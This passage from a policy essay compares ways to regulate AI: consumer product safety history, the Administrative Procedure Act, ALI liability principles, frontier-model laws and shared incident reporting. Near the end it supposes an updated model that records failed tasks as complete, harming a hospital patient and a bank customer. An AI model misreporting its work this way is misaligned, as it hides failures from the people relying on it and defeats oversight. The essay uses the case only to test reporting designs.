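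Companies and regulators would probably argue about what "adequately" means. The CPSC has faced boundary disputes before. In March 1977 a court ruled that the CPSC had no jurisdiction over aluminium wiring, although it was already developing a standard for it. GAO's *Safe Gift Giving This Holiday Season* (2014) counted eight agencies that directly oversee consumer products and at least twelve more that support them. That year GAO also warned that uncertainty over who regulates some boating products could leave hazards unregulated.

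The CPSC was also slow. A GAO report, *The Consumer Product Safety Commission Needs To Issue Safety Standards Faster* (1977), found that the agency had issued three standards under the Act in four years, for swimming pool slides, architectural glass and matchbooks. They took 834 days on average, although the law allowed 330. The three products accounted for less than 1 per cent of the consumer product injuries treated in emergency rooms in 1976.

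In 1981 Congress told the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to defer to industry's voluntary standards where these would reduce the risk enough and most companies would follow them. By 2018 the agency had issued only about 40 mandatory rules and bans under the Consumer Product Safety Act, which covers roughly 10,000 types of product, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*. The agency can still seek a recall of a product that has no standard, but usually after the product is on sale.

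The 1972 Act therefore filled many gaps without leading to a code. The CPSC still enforces the hazardous substances statute as a separate law. Because one agency enforces all of these laws, there may be little pressure to merge them. An AI version of the Act would also need a wider scope. A talking toy is a consumer product, but a downloaded chatbot may not be an "article", and a model that its developer uses only in the laboratory has no consumers.

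### The same procedures for every regulator

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 gave federal agencies common procedures for making rules and deciding cases, while each agency kept its own field. If the FDA wants to require makers of X-ray software to record the software's errors, it must generally publish a proposal, take written comments and explain the final rule. The Federal Aviation Administration must do the same before making a rule on AI in cockpits. A company that supplies both fields can object to either rule through the same process, and courts review both rules under the same general standards.

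The Act leaves the content of the rules to each agency, so it doesn't set an error limit for the FDA. Each agency's own statute determines whether the agency must hold a hearing like a trial. The Act also lets an agency skip the comment stage for good cause, and it exempts subjects such as military affairs and grants.

Congress could write common procedures partly because a committee had spent two years studying what the agencies did. President Roosevelt had the Attorney General appoint it in 1939. According to Hart (1941), in *Final Report of the Attorney General's Committee on Administrative Procedure*, the committee's staff lawyers produced 27 studies. The lawyers watched hearings, examined files and sent their drafts to the agencies for comment. The Senate Committee on the Judiciary (1945) drew on these studies when it revised the bill.

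In December 1940, Roosevelt vetoed a stricter bill and asked Congress to wait for the committee's report. The committee's majority then proposed a bill of about twelve pages, while three dissenters proposed a thirty-page "Code of Standards". After a wartime pause, both houses passed the final Act without a dissenting vote. The Department of Justice described the Act's aim as "relative uniformity".

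Some historians see the Act as a hard bargain between supporters and opponents of Roosevelt's New Deal. Rabkin, in *The Origins of the APA*, thinks they exaggerate the partisanship and that the final text owed far more to the dissenters than to the majority. On either account, legislators had detailed descriptions of the practices they were debating.

This is one of the better precedents for waiting, because investigators used the time to compare the agencies. Investigators could do the same for AI by visiting the medical, banking and aviation regulators and recording how each tests AI systems, investigates faults and decides which company is responsible. Their findings would help a later drafter see which differences are justified.

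Congress has never followed the Act by enacting a code of the agencies' substantive rules, and it hasn't always kept their procedures uniform. In 1981 it required the CPSC to complete extra steps before issuing most safety rules. In 2008, after companies had recalled millions of toys and other products, it let the agency use the simpler 1946 procedure for some rules. Common procedures also don't give agencies new authority. Even if every American regulator used the same AI testing form, none could require the developer of the hacking model to fill it in.

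### Principles that courts may adopt

A restatement sets out judge-made rules as if they were sections of a code, with comments and examples. The American Law Institute (ALI), which co-sponsored the commercial code, writes restatements, and courts are free to ignore them. The best-known section is 402A of its 1965 restatement of tort law. Under it, sellers are liable for unreasonably dangerous defective products even if they took every possible care. The commercial code's drafters had dropped a broad right for injured people to sue manufacturers, but most states accepted this strict liability rule within about twenty years of section 402A.

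Even so, the states did not end up with identical law. When the ALI revised its product rules in the 1990s, some states kept the 1965 version. An article summarised in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* argues that the revision in effect dropped one of the original tests for a defect.

Courts have decided too few AI cases for the ALI to restate. In October 2024 the ALI began writing "principles" instead, which recommend how courts and legislatures should adapt existing law. Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026) reports that the project's questions include whether AI is a product or a service, and how to divide liability among developers, companies that use the models, and end users.

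The project is still at an early stage, with only preliminary drafts as of May 2026. The American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026) lists no AI text among those that members voted on that month. The Institute scheduled a meeting on another preliminary draft for 30 October.

If a model orders the wrong dose, the principles, once finished, could help a court divide responsibility between the developer, the software supplier and the hospital. That would address the "operator" problem without new legislation. But the project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so it may not help a company whose network a model has broken into. Courts would also apply the principles only after harm had occurred.

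The American Law Institute's (ALI) *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists project participants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as judges, professors and lawyers who have represented injured people. Borrowers in 1951 had much less say in the commercial code. Still, a private body's influence depends on whether people trust it. On its page *American Law Institute*, ATRA, a business-backed group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, accuses the ALI of using restatements to expand liability. In February 2026, two senators asked the ALI to explain mass resignations from its copyright project (Currier, 2026).

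Britain is trying something similar. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce drafted a legal statement on liability for AI harms and took comments on it until February 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*.

### A narrow frontier law beside sectoral law

A legislature can also put model-level duties on a few frontier developers and leave existing regulators to oversee how AI is used. California and New York have begun to do this, and the federal bills of late 2026 would go further.

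This design covers the stages before a model becomes part of a product, where sectoral law is weakest. Medical and banking questions stay with regulators who understand those fields. The design would also make a later code easier to write, because the frontier law can start with one regulator and one set of definitions, and drafters would have little older law on training models to reconcile with it.

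One objection is that a computation threshold goes out of date. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations this year, and better methods cut that by two-thirds every year. Next year it will take 10²⁶, so a law for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will no longer cover a new model with that ability. Two years later, it will take about a tenth of that threshold. A power to designate models below the threshold, like the EU's, would therefore matter more each year.

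Another objection is that regulators' requirements might overlap. The FDA might ask a developer for much the same test results as the frontier regulator, in a different format. To reduce this duplication, the frontier regulator could test the model once and share its report, leaving the FDA to test only what the medical product adds. The FDA would then have to trust another agency's tests.

The hardest problem is divided responsibility. Suppose a software supplier retrains an AI model on patient records, and the new version ignores some warnings. The developer blames the retraining, and the supplier blames the original model. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, published a model state bill to address this problem. The bill would treat the frontier developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had substantially altered the AI model. The developer's safety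 protocols and pre-release testing would help determine whether the AI model was defective.

The bill would also allow joint and several liability, which lets an injured person collect the full award from any responsible company. If a court awards a patient $1 million and finds the developer 60 per cent responsible and a bankrupt supplier 40 per cent, the patient can collect all $1 million from the developer, rather than only $600,000. This protects the patient, but it gives developers a strong reason to argue that somebody else's changes were "substantial". Courts would face much the same dispute as they do over "operator".

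The design can also leave some AI systems uncovered. If a school used a tutoring program built on a small model, for example, the frontier law wouldn't cover the model, and there might be no safety regulator for the program. A residual law or a general duty would have to fill that gap.

### Keeping separate rules compatible

Lawmakers can add four tools to any of these designs: shared definitions, a common format for reporting incidents, bodies that propose unified laws, and review dates. The first three have some historical support, but the case for review dates is mostly conjecture.

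**Shared definitions.** A legislature can define "developer", "deployer" and "serious incident" once, and have each sectoral statute refer to those definitions "as amended". Without the words "as amended", a court may apply a definition as it stood when the sectoral statute passed. Cross-references are safer than copies because drafters tend to alter what they copy, as they did with the extradition clause. The 1972 Act used cross-references to mark its boundaries, for instance by taking its definition of "food" from food and drug law.

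This record supports sharing technical definitions. There is much less evidence that regulators will agree on who should pay or interpret the same words in the same way. Overlapping duties like those in Britain's 1974 Act would avoid part of that problem.

**Using one incident format across sectors makes later codification easier.** The current *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2025) has a single reporting duty for nearly everything the Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates. A company that learns of a serious hazard must tell the agency immediately, whichever of the agency's statutes covers the product. This is a good but imperfect precedent for AI, because these reports all go to one agency, whereas AI reports would come from sectors with different regulators.

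The CPSC also collects injury data from a sample of emergency rooms, so it can count injuries that no manufacturer has reported. In 1977 the sample had 119 hospitals. But the data often showed which product had hurt somebody but not why, which made standards harder to write. In *New rules?*, a study of British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions, Davies and Smakman (2024) likewise found that some sectors monitor products poorly after sale. They recommend giving AI regulators powers to demand information and investigate particular harms.

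**Review dates.** A review clause requires officials to report on a law by a set date. The 1972 Act required the CPSC to send Congress a report every year, with recommendations for new legislation. Yet the last major reform, in 2008, followed a wave of recalls in 2007. Reports may give legislators better material when they decide to act, but this history isn't evidence that reports make them act. A sunset clause, under which the law expires on a set date, puts more pressure on them, but it also lets opponents get rid of a safety law by blocking its renewal.

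**A body that proposes unified laws.** Three temporary bodies led to general statutes fairly quickly:

| Body | Appointed or created | Reported | General statute | Years from start to statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US committee on administrative procedure | 1939 | 1941 | 1946 | 7 |
| US commission on product safety | 1967 | 1970 | 1972 | 5 |
| Robens Committee, Britain | 1970 | 1972 | 1974 | 4 |

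These are all successes, so we can infer little from them about how often such bodies fail. GAO's long campaign for a single food agency and Germany's draft environmental code both failed.

The product safety commission had an unusual advantage because one of its members, Michael Pertschuk, was chief counsel to the Senate committee that would handle its bill, and its report included a draft act. A law could similarly require an AI body to deliver a draft bill to a named committee, not just a list of recommendations. Requiring the committee to vote on the bill might help too, but none of these precedents shows whether it would.

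### One fault in three workplaces

Suppose a developer updates a model, and the new version sometimes records failed tasks as complete. In a hospital, a patient misses an antibiotic and becomes seriously ill. At a bank, a fraud alert goes unchecked and a customer loses $4,000. In a factory, a brake test never takes place, but an engineer discovers this before anyone is hurt.

| | Sectoral law without the tools | Frontier and sectoral law with the tools |
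|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The hospital. The bank's loss is too small to report, and the factory has no injury | All three, because the shared definition includes serious near misses |
| What the report identifies | The hospital's ordering software | The software, the model and the version |
| Who sees the pattern | Probably nobody | A central office that compares reports from every sector |
| What happens next | The medical regulator has the ordering software fixed, while the bank and factory keep using the faulty model | The frontier regulator orders the developer to withdraw the update, and sectoral regulators check for harm already done |
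| What lawmakers learn | Hospital ordering software can fail | Banking and factory rules would have missed a fault that crossed sectors |

The reporting tools would be useful even without a frontier law, because the central office could warn the bank and the factory. But it could only ask the developer to withdraw the update, and the developer could refuse.

The central office would also need enough staff to read the reports. If 10,000 business customers each reported five near misses a year, it would receive 50,000 forms. Twenty people who each read ten forms a day for 220 days could read only 44,000. The office would do better to use software to group the reports by model and version, which is possible only if every sector's form has fields for both.
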